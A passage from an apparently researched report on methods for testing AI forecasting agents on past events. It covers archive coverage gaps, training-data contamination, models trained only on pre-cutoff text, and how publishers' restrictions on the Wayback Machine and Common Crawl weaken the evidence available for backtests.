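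FABENCH's agents had some advantages, since several were newer models and all could read more than news. But *ForecastGym* also tested a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which did worse than the market, scoring 0.208 against 0.176. In Forecast-Dojo, the market improved faster than the agents as events approached. Its average score fell from 0.597 in the first third of an event's life to 0.438 in the last third, while the agents' average fell only from 0.670 to 0.606. Taken together, the evidence suggests that agents still forecast less accurately than active markets, despite FABENCH's result.

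### What the archive leaves out

An agent can't use evidence that nobody collected. *ForecastGym* examined 111 cases in which models did much worse than the market. A language model that knew the outcomes looked for the fact that would have improved each forecast. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the forecasting models never saw as to information they misread. In one case, every search service returned projections that an album would sell at most 46,000 copies in its first week. The market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%, and the album sold 61,000. Traders presumably had sales data that did not appear in any article.

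A model made these attributions with hindsight, so the ratio is only approximate. But a direct test also found that the source of evidence had a large effect. Switching the search service changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four models in the main comparison differed by only 0.027 when they read the same evidence. If agents on a leaderboard use different archives, their ranks may therefore reflect differences in the archives rather than in forecasting ability.

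Gaps in coverage can also seriously bias which questions a benchmark keeps, as Hindcast shows. Ye and colleagues had a language model search Reddit for evidence on 3,427 resolved markets. They kept only those for which it found strong support for the side that later won, then balanced the outcomes and topics, which left 216. This filter excludes questions that Reddit never discussed, which can't test an agent's use of Reddit. But because it depends on the outcome, it also removes questions on which Reddit was confidently wrong.

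Suppose Reddit users clearly favour one side in each of 100 markets, and that side wins in 60 of them. A careful forecaster gives the favoured side a 60% chance every time, while a credulous one gives it 95%.

| | Careful forecaster | Credulous forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 markets | 0.240 | 0.363 |
| The 60 that Reddit got right | 0.160 | 0.0025 |

On the full set, the careful forecaster has the better Brier score. If the tester keeps only the questions that Reddit got right, the credulous forecaster looks almost perfect. Hindcast's selection was less extreme, and its models scored far from perfectly, but its estimate of how much retrieval helps is still probably too high. The balancing also lowered the share of markets that resolved no, from 83% in the original set to 51% in the final set.

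Forecast-Dojo selects questions more safely by using a model that isn't shown the outcome to judge whether the archive holds enough evidence for an informed forecast. The selection therefore doesn't favour evidence that turned out to be right. This step and the check for leaks reduced the evaluation set from 378 events to 230. The remaining events are easier to research than most, so the results may not apply to obscure subjects.

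FABENCH's questions don't have to pass a coverage test, but the choice of archive documents can introduce bias even when every document is old. Its 684 Wikipedia articles are about people and topics named in the questions and their sources. The agents that wrote some of the questions could see the outcomes, so the sources for those questions may have named someone who became important only later. Including every article in a broad category would avoid this risk.

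The best remedy is to choose the questions before looking at the archive and to keep them all. A model that has no information about the outcomes can then rate how well the archive covers each question, and the tester can report separate scores for well-covered and poorly covered questions.

### Checking a finished backtest

Before trusting a backtest, the tester should run the same models on the same questions with no retrieval. An unusually good score suggests that the models learned some outcomes in training or that the questions hint at their answers. The score should be compared with what a forecaster would get by always giving the base rate. In FABENCH, 62% of the answers are yes, so always forecasting 62% would score 51.5 on the Brier Index, compared with 50 for always forecasting 50%. The best model without retrieval, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 55.0. General knowledge could easily explain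 its 3.5-point lead over the base rate, but the model may also have known a few of the answers.

The timing of a model's successes can also help reveal contamination. Claude Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, close to the forecast dates in the third edition of Bench to the Future. If the model had learned outcomes from that data, its lead should have been largest on the questions that resolved soonest. FutureSearch found that its lead was, if anything, slightly larger on questions that resolved later.

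If the agents could also search the web, the next check is to run them with the archive alone. In FABENCH, the archive alone produced about four fifths of the gain from the archive and web together. Screened web search alone scored 0.92 points higher than the archive alone, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 1.77. Wang and colleagues infer that leaks through the reviewer explain at most this small lead. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the lead is a net figure. If web pages misled the models on some questions, as with the Indian test flight, leaks on others could have added more than 0.92 points.

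When comparing two systems, the tester should take the difference between their scores on each question and calculate a confidence interval for the average difference. In the third edition of Bench to the Future, FutureSearch's own system scored 0.116 (0.109 to 0.123) and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120 (0.113 to 0.128). The intervals overlap, but the two systems tend to do badly on the same questions, partly because FutureSearch's combines several agents' forecasts, including Claude Opus 5's. Comparing them question by question gives a difference of 0.005, which chance would produce less than once in 1,000 times. Liptay and colleagues report that the second edition's 1,417 questions are enough to detect differences as small as 0.004.

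Repeated forecasts of one event don't count as separate questions. Forecast-Dojo has 3,188 scheduled forecasts per model in each setting, but they cover only 230 events. Treating the forecasts as independent could make a confidence interval almost four times too narrow, so Forecast-Dojo resamples whole events. The real solution is to run more questions, but that is expensive. FutureSearch estimates that one full run of its benchmark costs more than $6,000 with the newest models at maximum effort.

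Both systems must also have answered the same version of the question set. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the third edition of Bench to the Future has 1,907 questions. FutureSearch now lists 2,386, with 500 more yes-or-no questions and 21 fewer numeric ones.

The last check is whether success in the backtest carries over to live forecasting. FutureSearch's system leads the company's own backtest, and its entries have done well elsewhere. One came second of 284 in a Metaculus tournament for bots in summer 2026, and its best entry on ForecastBench ranks 19th of 506. These results are encouraging for one developer's systems, but they don't show that the backtest ranks other models correctly.

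A more direct test would use the same questions twice. The tester has a model forecast open questions with live search and records its answers. Once the questions have resolved, the same version of the model forecasts them again from the archive, with t0 set to the day of the live forecasts. Under the assumptions used above, about 240 questions would be enough to measure the average difference in Brier score to within 0.02. If the backtest score is clearly better, later information is probably leaking in; if it is clearly worse, the archive probably lacks evidence that live search found. Because these two errors can cancel out, the logs for the questions with the largest differences are worth reading even when the averages agree.

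## Testing forecasts of events the model may have read about

Few questions are new to the latest models, and most of those are short-term. Testers would therefore like to use older events as well, because there are far more of them and their long-term outcomes are known. To find out now how well a model predicts ten years ahead, a tester has to set the forecast date in 2016 or earlier.

A frozen archive can limit what the model reads to what was public in 2016, but it can't remove what the model learned in training from text written over the following decade. Testers have tried telling models to ignore that knowledge, and have also trained new models without it.

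### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Any of the models might have learned the answers to the 201 questions that resolved before the earliest model's cutoff, but none could have learned the answers to the 276 that resolved after the latest. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge available before 1 January 2023, a date before any of the outcomes. The researchers reasoned that a model able to do this should score about as well on the older questions as on the newer ones.

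Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. The instruction removed 48% of that advantage in Brier score. It worked best on business questions, where it removed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it removed 33%. Wars and elections get so much coverage that models probably learn their outcomes especially well.

Greater difficulty alone does not explain the models' worse scores on the newer questions. Metaculus forecasters' predictions from the first two weeks of each question had Brier scores of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that quarter, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was in September, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions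 that were new to both models.

The 52% may still overstate the effect of memory, because even a model that followed the instruction should find the older questions easier. It would be forecasting from January 2023, at most 16 months before the older questions resolved but at least two years before the newer ones did. The human scores don't correct for this difference, because people forecast each question soon after it opened.

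The instruction clearly failed in some cases. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, which it should not have used.

### Why clean reasoning proves little

Slips like that were rare. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o search the models' written reasoning for information from after January 2023, and its verdicts matched human reviewers' on 94% of a sample of 36. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, 98.8% of answers from reasoning models (trained to work through a problem before replying) contained no such information, compared with 98.2% for the other models. But the reasoning models had a larger gap between older and newer questions, 0.097 versus 0.067.

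One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires are relatively rare, suggested 10–20% as a starting point and forecast 4%. There was no ceasefire. A careful forecaster might also have gone down to 4%, and nothing in the model's answer shows whether knowledge of 2023 influenced its forecast.

Even a small push can greatly improve a score, as Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out. Suppose later knowledge moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the outcome. The Brier score then becomes

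new score = (1 − w)² × honest score

If a model honestly forecasts a 40% chance of an event that then happens, its Brier score is 0.36, where lower is better. If it instead uses its knowledge of the outcome to move the forecast halfway to 100%, the forecast becomes 70% and the score falls to 0.09. That is three quarters of the improvement it would get by forecasting 100%. A model can often justify 70% as easily as 40% without mentioning anything it shouldn't know.

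Instructing a model to ignore everything after a given date works better when the question asks directly for the fact to be ignored. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), three models switched to the answer that fitted the earlier date for about 82.5% of such questions. The rate fell to 19.2% when the later event affected the answer only indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them came later. Most forecasting questions are of this indirect kind.

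Reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions, with success rates of about 70% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50% for OpenAI's o3. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' results, but the tasks differ. In the Olympics question, a model can identify the pandemic and set it aside, but a probability may reflect many small pieces of later knowledge, with no single piece to exclude. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) proposes recall-based prompts to improve results on indirect questions, but finds that ordinary step-by-step prompts can make those results worse.

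### Comparing questions from before and after the cutoff

Another option is to keep the older questions but report them separately. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) did this for 120 questions that models answered without search, separating those that opened before each model's cutoff from those that opened later. The figures for earlier questions in this table are calculated from the paper's published totals.

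| Model | Cutoff | All 120 questions | Opened before cutoff | Opened after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 69.2% correct | 83% of 65 | 52.7% of 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2025 | 65.0% | 79% of 52 | 54.4% of 68 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | May 2025 | 60.0% | 69% of 52 | 52.9% of 68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 67.5% | 75% of 12 | 66.7% of 108 |

GPT-5.4 had the best overall score of these models and the worst score on questions that opened after its cutoff. The samples are small, but its drop of about 30 points (95% confidence interval roughly 14 to 47) is unlikely to be due to chance.

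Chi and colleagues attribute the drop to memorized facts. But I doubt that memorized outcomes explain most of it. They split the questions by opening date, and most questions in the full benchmark resolved between December 2025 and February 2026, so GPT-5.4 could not have read those outcomes by August 2025. It may have had fresher background knowledge about the earlier questions, or questions that stay open for a long time may be easier. GPT-4o, which has a cutoff of October 2023, answered the same 120 questions, so splitting its score at August 2025 would help show which explanation is right.

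Fresher knowledge alone can produce a sizeable gap in scores between earlier and later questions. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale after adjusting for the crowd's score. They also prove that evaluators can't distinguish memory from fresh knowledge using past forecasts and outcomes alone, however many they have. They also need an outside reference, such as a similar model with an earlier cutoff.

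### Training a model only on old text

A model that has never read later text has nothing to ignore. Three recent projects have trained such models from scratch.

| | DatedGPT | Talkie | TypewriterLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | Twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024 | End of 1930 | 1913 |
| Parameters | 1.3 billion each | 13 billion | 7.24 billion |
| Training text | About 100 billion tokens of web pages per model | 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases | 54 billion tokens, nearly all from library books |
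| How the text was dated | Common Crawl's capture date | Document records, plus a filter for anachronisms | Library records, plus filters for modern additions |

DatedGPT's cutoffs are the most reliable because they are based on capture dates. To check them, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, measured each model's perplexity on company news headlines from successive quarters. The 2020 model's perplexity began rising steadily around 2020, and the other models' perplexity did the same at their own cutoffs.

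There were no web crawls in 1913, so the developers of historical models have to rely on the dates in library records. A scan of an old book may also include a modern introduction, footnote or library stamp. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) filtered their documents with a classifier meant to detect anachronistic phrases. They also found that modern image-reading models transcribe scans with fewer errors than older software but sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

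The filter missed some documents. An earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 events from the New York Times feature "On This Day" were to Talkie. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, but an average like this can't reveal a few leaked facts.

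### Testing TypewriterLM on 2,344 events

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, combined a test of surprise with a test of recall. They took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025, and gave the models a description of each event with its year. They measured surprise as

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to each token and B is the length of the text in bytes. Dividing by bytes allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently. The base version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.60 on later ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed roughly level across the centuries.

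The recall test had four steps:

1. Remove 196 events whose descriptions contained a year, leaving 2,148.
2. Ask Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite about the rest, and keep the 1,744 for which it gave the right year and showed knowledge of the event.
3. Ask each historical model whether it knows of the event, what it was and when it happened.
4. Have Gemini grade the answers. A strict pass requires the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. A loose pass requires only some correct information that wasn't in the question.

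Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of TypewriterLM on different numbers of example conversations. The table compares them with the conversational version of Talkie.

| Model | Events before cutoff, strict | Events before cutoff, loose | Events after cutoff, strict | Events after cutoff, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
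| Talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The low rates for later events may understate how many leaked into the training text, because TypewriterLM also recalls few of the earlier events that the text should cover. The version with more examples earned a loose pass on about seven of the 1,168 later events. If it recalls leaked events as often as legitimate ones, about 20% of the time, its training text may cover about 35 later events. The true number could be lower if some of the seven were lucky guesses, or higher if an event mentioned briefly in one stray document is harder to recall than one described in many books. The test also covers only events that Gemini can recall, so it would miss leaks about obscure ones.

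Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to library records, which may date a volume of a journal or annual report by the year its series began. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which started in 1789. Checking the date of each volume would have excluded both sources.

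A few misdated documents can affect a forecast. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on news-style documents about forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. A single document that stated the outcome improved the Brier score on that question by about 0.01 on average, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. These documents came late in training, so they probably had more effect than a single misdated document in a large training set would.

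### How fine-tuning brings back the present

A model trained only on old text can continue a passage but needs further training to answer questions well. Ordinary training examples would introduce modern facts and habits, so Levine and colleagues started with examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it, which they acknowledge gives Talkie some modern behaviour. After this training, the smaller version wrote in the numbered-list style of web articles.

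DatedGPT and TypewriterLM use a stricter rule. Every answer in their fine-tuning examples may use only words from a source document written before the cutoff, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". A program rejects answers that break the rule. This keeps out new names and terms, but a modern model that helps write the examples could still arrange old words into a claim that isn't in the source. Modern models also influence which passages and questions become examples.

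### What small models can show

Models with strict cutoffs are still much weaker than the ones people most want to test. DatedGPT's 2024 model scores about 24% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. TypewriterLM scores 43.3% on a set of easy school science questions, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Some of this disadvantage comes from the tests. When Levine and colleagues compared Talkie with an identical model trained on modern web pages, removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduces a model with a 1999 cutoff, which leaves more than two decades of events for testing, but notes that limiting training data this way reduces performance.

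Even tests on weak models can reveal the effect of hindsight. Yan and colleagues had DatedGPT models label 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. When the previous year's model labelled each year's headlines, a one-standard-deviation rise in the signal from those labels predicted a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model labelled all the headlines, the figure was 0.330. The difference probably reflects some knowledge of what happened next, although the 2024 model is also slightly better on general tests.

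These models also show how well a forecaster can guess without any memory of the outcome. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth was above 2% in that quarter. A model with a 2011 cutoff achieved an AUC of 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024. The same score from a modern model would therefore not be evidence of memory, even though 0.5 is the usual baseline for guessing.

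Using a small dated model as a control for a leading one is harder. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in a Qwen model when they used GPT-5 as the control, but their leakage estimate rose to 0.055 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. A weak control may have little recent knowledge, so the stronger model's legitimate advantage looks like leakage. Larger models also memorize more, as Murphy notes, so hindsight may affect a leading model more than it affects DatedGPT.

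Dated models may be more immediately useful for checking the other parts of a backtest. Suppose a model with a 2016 cutoff reads documents from an archive frozen in 2016 and predicts later events suspiciously well. If its training data is clean, the extra information must have come from the archive or from the wording and choice of the questions. A tester can then fix the archive or the questions before giving them to a stronger model.

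## How access restrictions change what archives can support

Models trained only on old text are still weak, so most backtests will keep testing leading models on recent events. These tests depend on archives of the past year or two, during which many publishers and platforms have restricted archiving.

### Blocking, hiding, limiting and deleting

There are four kinds of access restriction, though news reports tend to call them all "blocking". Blocking a crawler prevents new copies. Hiding leaves stored copies in place but stops the public from finding or opening them, while deletion destroys them. A limit on bulk access lets people read single pages but not download a whole collection.

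| Restriction | Example | What remains | Use it harms most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the crawler | The New York Times and the Wayback Machine | Copies made before the block | Backtests on later events |
| Hiding stored copies | The Guardian's articles in the Wayback Machine | Copies that outsiders can't reach | Building new frozen archives and auditing old ones |
| Limiting bulk access | Pushshift since May 2023 | Access for approved users | Contamination searches, which scan whole collections |
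| Deleting copies | Publishers' requests to Common Crawl | Nothing, if the archive complies | Contamination searches, and any rerun of an old test |

An archive can show hidden copies again if the publisher agrees, but nobody can go back and save the pages a blocked crawler missed.

### News sites and the Wayback Machine

In January 2026, the New York Times confirmed to Nieman Lab that it was "hard blocking" the Internet Archive's crawlers, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. At the end of 2025, it had also added one of them, archive.org_bot, to its robots.txt file, which lists the crawlers a site wants to keep out. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, so "hard blocking" presumably means that the Times's servers reject their requests.

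The Guardian instead excluded itself from the Archive's APIs and filtered its articles out of the Wayback Machine's URL search. Its regional homepages and topic pages are still available. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that the Guardian does not block the crawler, so the Archive may still be saving articles that it could show later.

USA Today Co., the largest American newspaper chain, added two bots associated with the Archive to its sites' robots.txt files in 2025. The Wayback Machine also hides at least one of the chain's papers, the Des Moines Register.

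Nieman Lab has counted these restrictions twice. In January it checked 1,167 news sites in a database kept by the journalist Ben Welsh and found 241 that disallowed at least one Archive bot. USA Today Co. owned 87% of those 241 sites. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, counted 382 sites by May, including 342 local outlets. Five of the seven largest local news publishers in the United States owned many of the sites.

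The increase may partly reflect a change in method. For the May count, Deck and Tameez added a bot called Heritrix to their list and checked some sites outside Welsh's database, so some of the 141 additional sites may already have had restrictions in January.

These counts also measure what publishers intend, not how many pages the archive has lost. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told Nieman Lab that it doesn't use three of the bots often associated with it. Nieman Lab's list includes one of them, ia_archiver-web.archive.org, because publishers disallow it thinking that the Archive uses it. The startup Originality AI used another, ia_archiverbot, for a separate count that WIRED cites, and found 23 major news sites blocking the Archive. The Archive may also crawl sites that disallow a bot it does use, since The Intercept (2023) reports that it announced in 2017 that it would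 stop following robots.txt and would take exclusion requests by email.

The clearest measured loss is the 87% fall in captures of 100 news homepages described earlier (Deck and Tameez, 2025), which Graham attributed to a breakdown in the Archive's own projects rather than to access restrictions. The effect on a backtest would vary greatly between outlets. CNN's homepage had 34,524 captures from 1 January to 15 May 2025 and only 1,903 in the following months, according to Mashable (2025). That is a fall from about 256 a day to fewer than 15, which would still be enough for most forecasting questions. Captures of the Kyiv Post's homepage fell from 85 a day to one, as Briefly's *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet* reports. In September, the archive had no copy of that homepage until more than 24 hours after an attack that the paper had covered, so a forecaster working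 from the archive would have missed a day of news just after the attack.

### Reddit and Common Crawl

According to Fortune (2026), Reddit cut off Pushshift in 2023 and barred the Wayback Machine in 2025 over similar concerns about AI companies. Techdirt's explanation is that Reddit sells its users' conversations to AI companies and didn't want the archive to offer a free copy.

Common Crawl is under pressure to stop collecting web pages and to remove those it already has. In early 2024, about a fifth of the 1,000 most popular websites blocked its crawler, CCBot, according to figures cited by the Reuters Institute. Rights Alliance announced in *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses’ content* (2024) that Danish media sites had gotten Common Crawl to stop crawling them by September 2024. Common Crawl then began publishing a registry of every legal opt-out request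 it receives (Common Crawl, 2025).

The requests grew in 2026. In late April, 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, opted out through the News/Media Alliance, a trade association (Bloomberg, *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI*, 2026). By June, the Alliance's entry in the registry covered more than 900 news websites (Tobitt, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, 2026). That month another trade body, Digital Content Next, told Common Crawl by letter to stop copying its members' protected content and remove what it already held.

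It is much less clear how much Common Crawl has deleted. It agreed to remove New York Times articles and confirmed a similar request from Danish publishers, but The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that material from both was still available. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, replied that nobody had claimed the work was instant or complete. *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) explains that Common Crawl can't edit its stored files without breaking their integrity, so it leaves the affected pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reports that Common Crawl is removing more than two million Dutch news articles, but "removing" could mean deleting or hiding them.

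Skrenta says that "no captures" in Common Crawl's index reflects how Common Crawl builds the index, not what its files contain. A tester who only looks up addresses might therefore conclude that a page was never in a crawl when the files still contain it. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by downloading the files and building their own index.

### The publishers' case and the replies

The Times says it blocks the Archive because the Wayback Machine gives AI companies and others "unfettered access" to its work without permission. USA Today Co. says it is protecting its intellectual property. Publishers also have a commercial motive. *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive* (2026) points out that they want to sell their back catalogues to AI companies. The News/Media Alliance argues in *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* that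 Common Crawl's free copies make such licences harder to sell.

The Guardian has not documented any AI company copying its articles from the Wayback Machine, and by May 2026 no publisher had confirmed a case to Nieman Lab. This is weak evidence that such copying doesn't happen, because publishers can't see activity on the Archive's servers. The complaint about Common Crawl has much better support, since most of the language models in the Mozilla study described earlier were trained on filtered versions of its data.

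Graham calls the publishers' concerns "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). He says the Wayback Machine is for human readers, and that the Archive limits how fast anyone can request pages, filters traffic and watches for new scraping patterns. He accepts that these systems could improve and says the Archive is working with publishers on them. He worries most that blocking will leave journalists and researchers without evidence.

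The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compares the blocks to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies of it. Its article, republished as Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026), argues that blocking will erase the web's historical record without stopping AI. That seems right for any company that can get the text elsewhere. But The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* points out that AI companies have more reason to turn to public archives as publishers make direct scraping harder, which partly supports the publishers.

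When the Archive limits access to stop companies from collecting millions of pages for training, it also stops AI evaluators from collecting them for a frozen archive.

### What each kind of test loses

Access restrictions affect cutoff checks least, because Wikipedia's revision history is still open and Cheng and colleagues got stable results from as few as 100 articles. Questions about events can come from official statistics, sports results or share prices. But these sources may not stay open. Fines Schlumberger (2026), in *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA*, describes AI companies' demand for free data as a strain on Wikipedia and open research collections too.

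Access restrictions can distort a check of a model's training cutoff. If publishers block AI developers as well as archives, newer models may learn less about recent events, so their scores would start to fall earlier and the measured cutoff would be too early. A check based only on Wikipedia could also miss newer training text from another source, such as a licensed news feed.

The effect on contamination searches depends on where the developer gets its training data. Suppose a forum posts the answers to a benchmark and blocks CCBot. If the developer trains only on Common Crawl, the page will be missing from both the training data and the search, so the search result will be correct. If the developer has its own crawler or a licence from the forum, the model may learn the answers while the search misses them. An outsider usually can't tell which has happened. Reddit is probably a more serious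 gap than newspapers, since people are more likely to discuss test questions on a forum than in a news report.

Models have already trained on old crawls, so deleting the crawls would remove evidence of what was in the training data without erasing what the models learned from it.

Access restrictions hurt backtests most because backtests need a wide range of recent news. Testing a model whose training ended in mid-2026 requires questions from after that date, and by then some publishers, such as the Times, were already blocking the Wayback Machine.

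The loss may also fall more heavily on reliable sources. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that reputable news sites were substantially more likely than misinformation sites to restrict AI crawlers through robots.txt. An archive that respects these restrictions may keep a rumour but lose the report that corrected it. Weaker sources could lower a backtest score even if the number of documents stayed the same, since Hindcast's models did worse on questions where Reddit offered mostly fans' enthusiasm. The blocks on local papers matter for questions about state elections, court cases and city governments, which may have no national coverage.

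Access restrictions may also distort comparisons of models over time. *INFINI-NEWS Corpus* has about 40% fewer articles from 2025 than from 2022, though nobody has shown how much of the drop is due to blocking. If an older model forecasts from the 2022 articles and a newer one from the 2025 articles, the newer model has fewer articles to draw on, so progress may look slower than it is.

### Licensed text that outsiders can't search

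Critics can argue that these restrictions give AI developers an advantage over the people who test their models. If a publisher keeps its articles out of public archives but sells them to a developer, the developer can train on text that no outside evaluator can search for test questions or their answers. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, describe technology firms "locking up data through exclusive agreements" while publishers put up defences and less information remains openly available.

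The argument is correct about searches, but outsiders used to have less than it implies. Common Crawl was always an imperfect substitute for a developer's training data, and licensing makes it a worse one because more of that data now comes from sources Common Crawl doesn't cover.

Evaluators can also test the model directly. Someone with a subscription to a local paper could write questions about details that no other outlet reported, such as the vote count at a council meeting. If a model without search answers many of them correctly, it must have learned from the paper or from something that copied it. As with other recall tests, wrong answers would be only weak evidence that the model hadn't been trained on the paper.

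The argument is stronger for membership inference, because those tests need matched sets of texts, which an evaluator can't build without collecting an outlet's articles in bulk.

A licence might help evaluators, because it creates a record of what a developer received and when. A crawl of the open web doesn't provide such a clear boundary. If publishers required developers to disclose the dates covered by each licence, evaluators would know the earliest date that part of the training data could end, but not whether that data included a particular question.

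### Measuring the damage

Robots.txt files can't show how much an archive has lost, but a tester can measure the loss by comparing captures before and after a block:

1. List the outlets that the backtest needs, and choose similar outlets that have not blocked the archive as a comparison.
2. Date each block. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used archived snapshots to follow restrictions over time, and Common Crawl's registry lists the legal requests it has received.
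3. For each outlet and month, count the articles published, using the outlet's own site map or feed where possible.
4. Count how many of those articles have at least one usable capture. Repeated captures of one article count once, and error pages don't count.
5. Record the delay between publication and first capture. An article that the crawler saved three weeks late may be useless in a backtest that filters by capture date.
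6. Compare the change with the change at the comparison outlets.
7. Repeat the count a few months later, in case the archive had saved pages but not yet indexed them.

The comparison outlets are essential because USA Today Co. added its restrictions in 2025, the same year the Archive's own projects broke down. Anyone who looked only at that company's papers could have blamed the restrictions for losses that would have happened anyway.

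Here is an invented example for an outlet that publishes 1,000 articles a month.

| | Articles captured before the block | Articles captured after the block |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked outlet | 80% | 20% |
| Comparison outlets | 75% | 50% |

The blocked outlet's coverage fell from 80% to 20%, but the comparison outlets' coverage fell by a third over the same period. Without the block, the outlet's coverage would probably have fallen by a third too, to about 53%. The block therefore accounts for an estimated 33 of the 60 percentage points lost, or about 330 articles a month. The other 27 points probably reflect problems with the archive itself.

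The calculation assumes that the archive's problems would have affected both groups equally. That is more plausible if the two groups' captures rose and fell together in the months before the block. Sites with the same owner shouldn't count as independent cases. USA Today Co. owned about 210 of the sites in the January count, and all of its sites in the sample disallowed the same two bots, so the blocking looks like a single company decision. A tester who estimates uncertainty by resampling should resample owners rather than sites.

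Some losses can't be measured by counting captures. The Guardian's articles may be in the Archive, but outsiders can't count them, so a tester should list such outlets as hidden instead of recording zero captures.

### Which remedies would help

For backtests, the most dependable remedy is to save the evidence while a question is open, as FutureSearch and *ForecastGym* do. The amount of material is manageable. At *ForecastGym*'s average of 374 web addresses per question, the 240 questions suggested earlier for comparing live and archived forecasts would require saving about 90,000 pages. But testers must plan ahead, and copyright may prevent them from sharing the pages with other researchers.

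A tester can make a private collection more trustworthy by publishing a hash of each page on the day of capture. If someone later doubts the collection, the tester can show the text to an auditor, who can check that it produces the same hash. A match proves that the text existed when the hash was published, but not that it came from its claimed source. The hash also can't restore a page if the tester loses it.

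Publishing hashes of licensed text would let testers search it, but could also reveal the text. Suppose a developer published a hash of every 13-word sequence in its training data so that testers could look for matches with their benchmark questions. Anyone who knew the first 12 words of an article, perhaps from a free preview, could try every word in a dictionary as the thirteenth until the resulting hash matched a published one, then move along one word and repeat. With a dictionary of 100,000 words, recovering a 1,000-word article would take about 100 million attempts, which an ordinary computer could finish in minutes. The developer or a trusted third party would therefore have to keep the hashes private and answer testers' queries itself.

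Researchers can also release a list of each document's web address, capture time and hash instead of the text, and other teams can retrieve the documents themselves. This reduces the copyright risk, but the list becomes less useful as archives hide or delete pages. If 10% of the remaining documents disappeared each year, 73% would be left after three years. Losses would probably cluster in particular outlets, so some questions could lose all their evidence.

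An identifier for a Common Crawl page can include the file that contains the page and the page's position in that file. A published list of these identifiers might still lead people to pages that Common Crawl has hidden at a publisher's request. That would help others repeat a test but undermine the publisher's request, so researchers should decide how to handle removals before they release anything.

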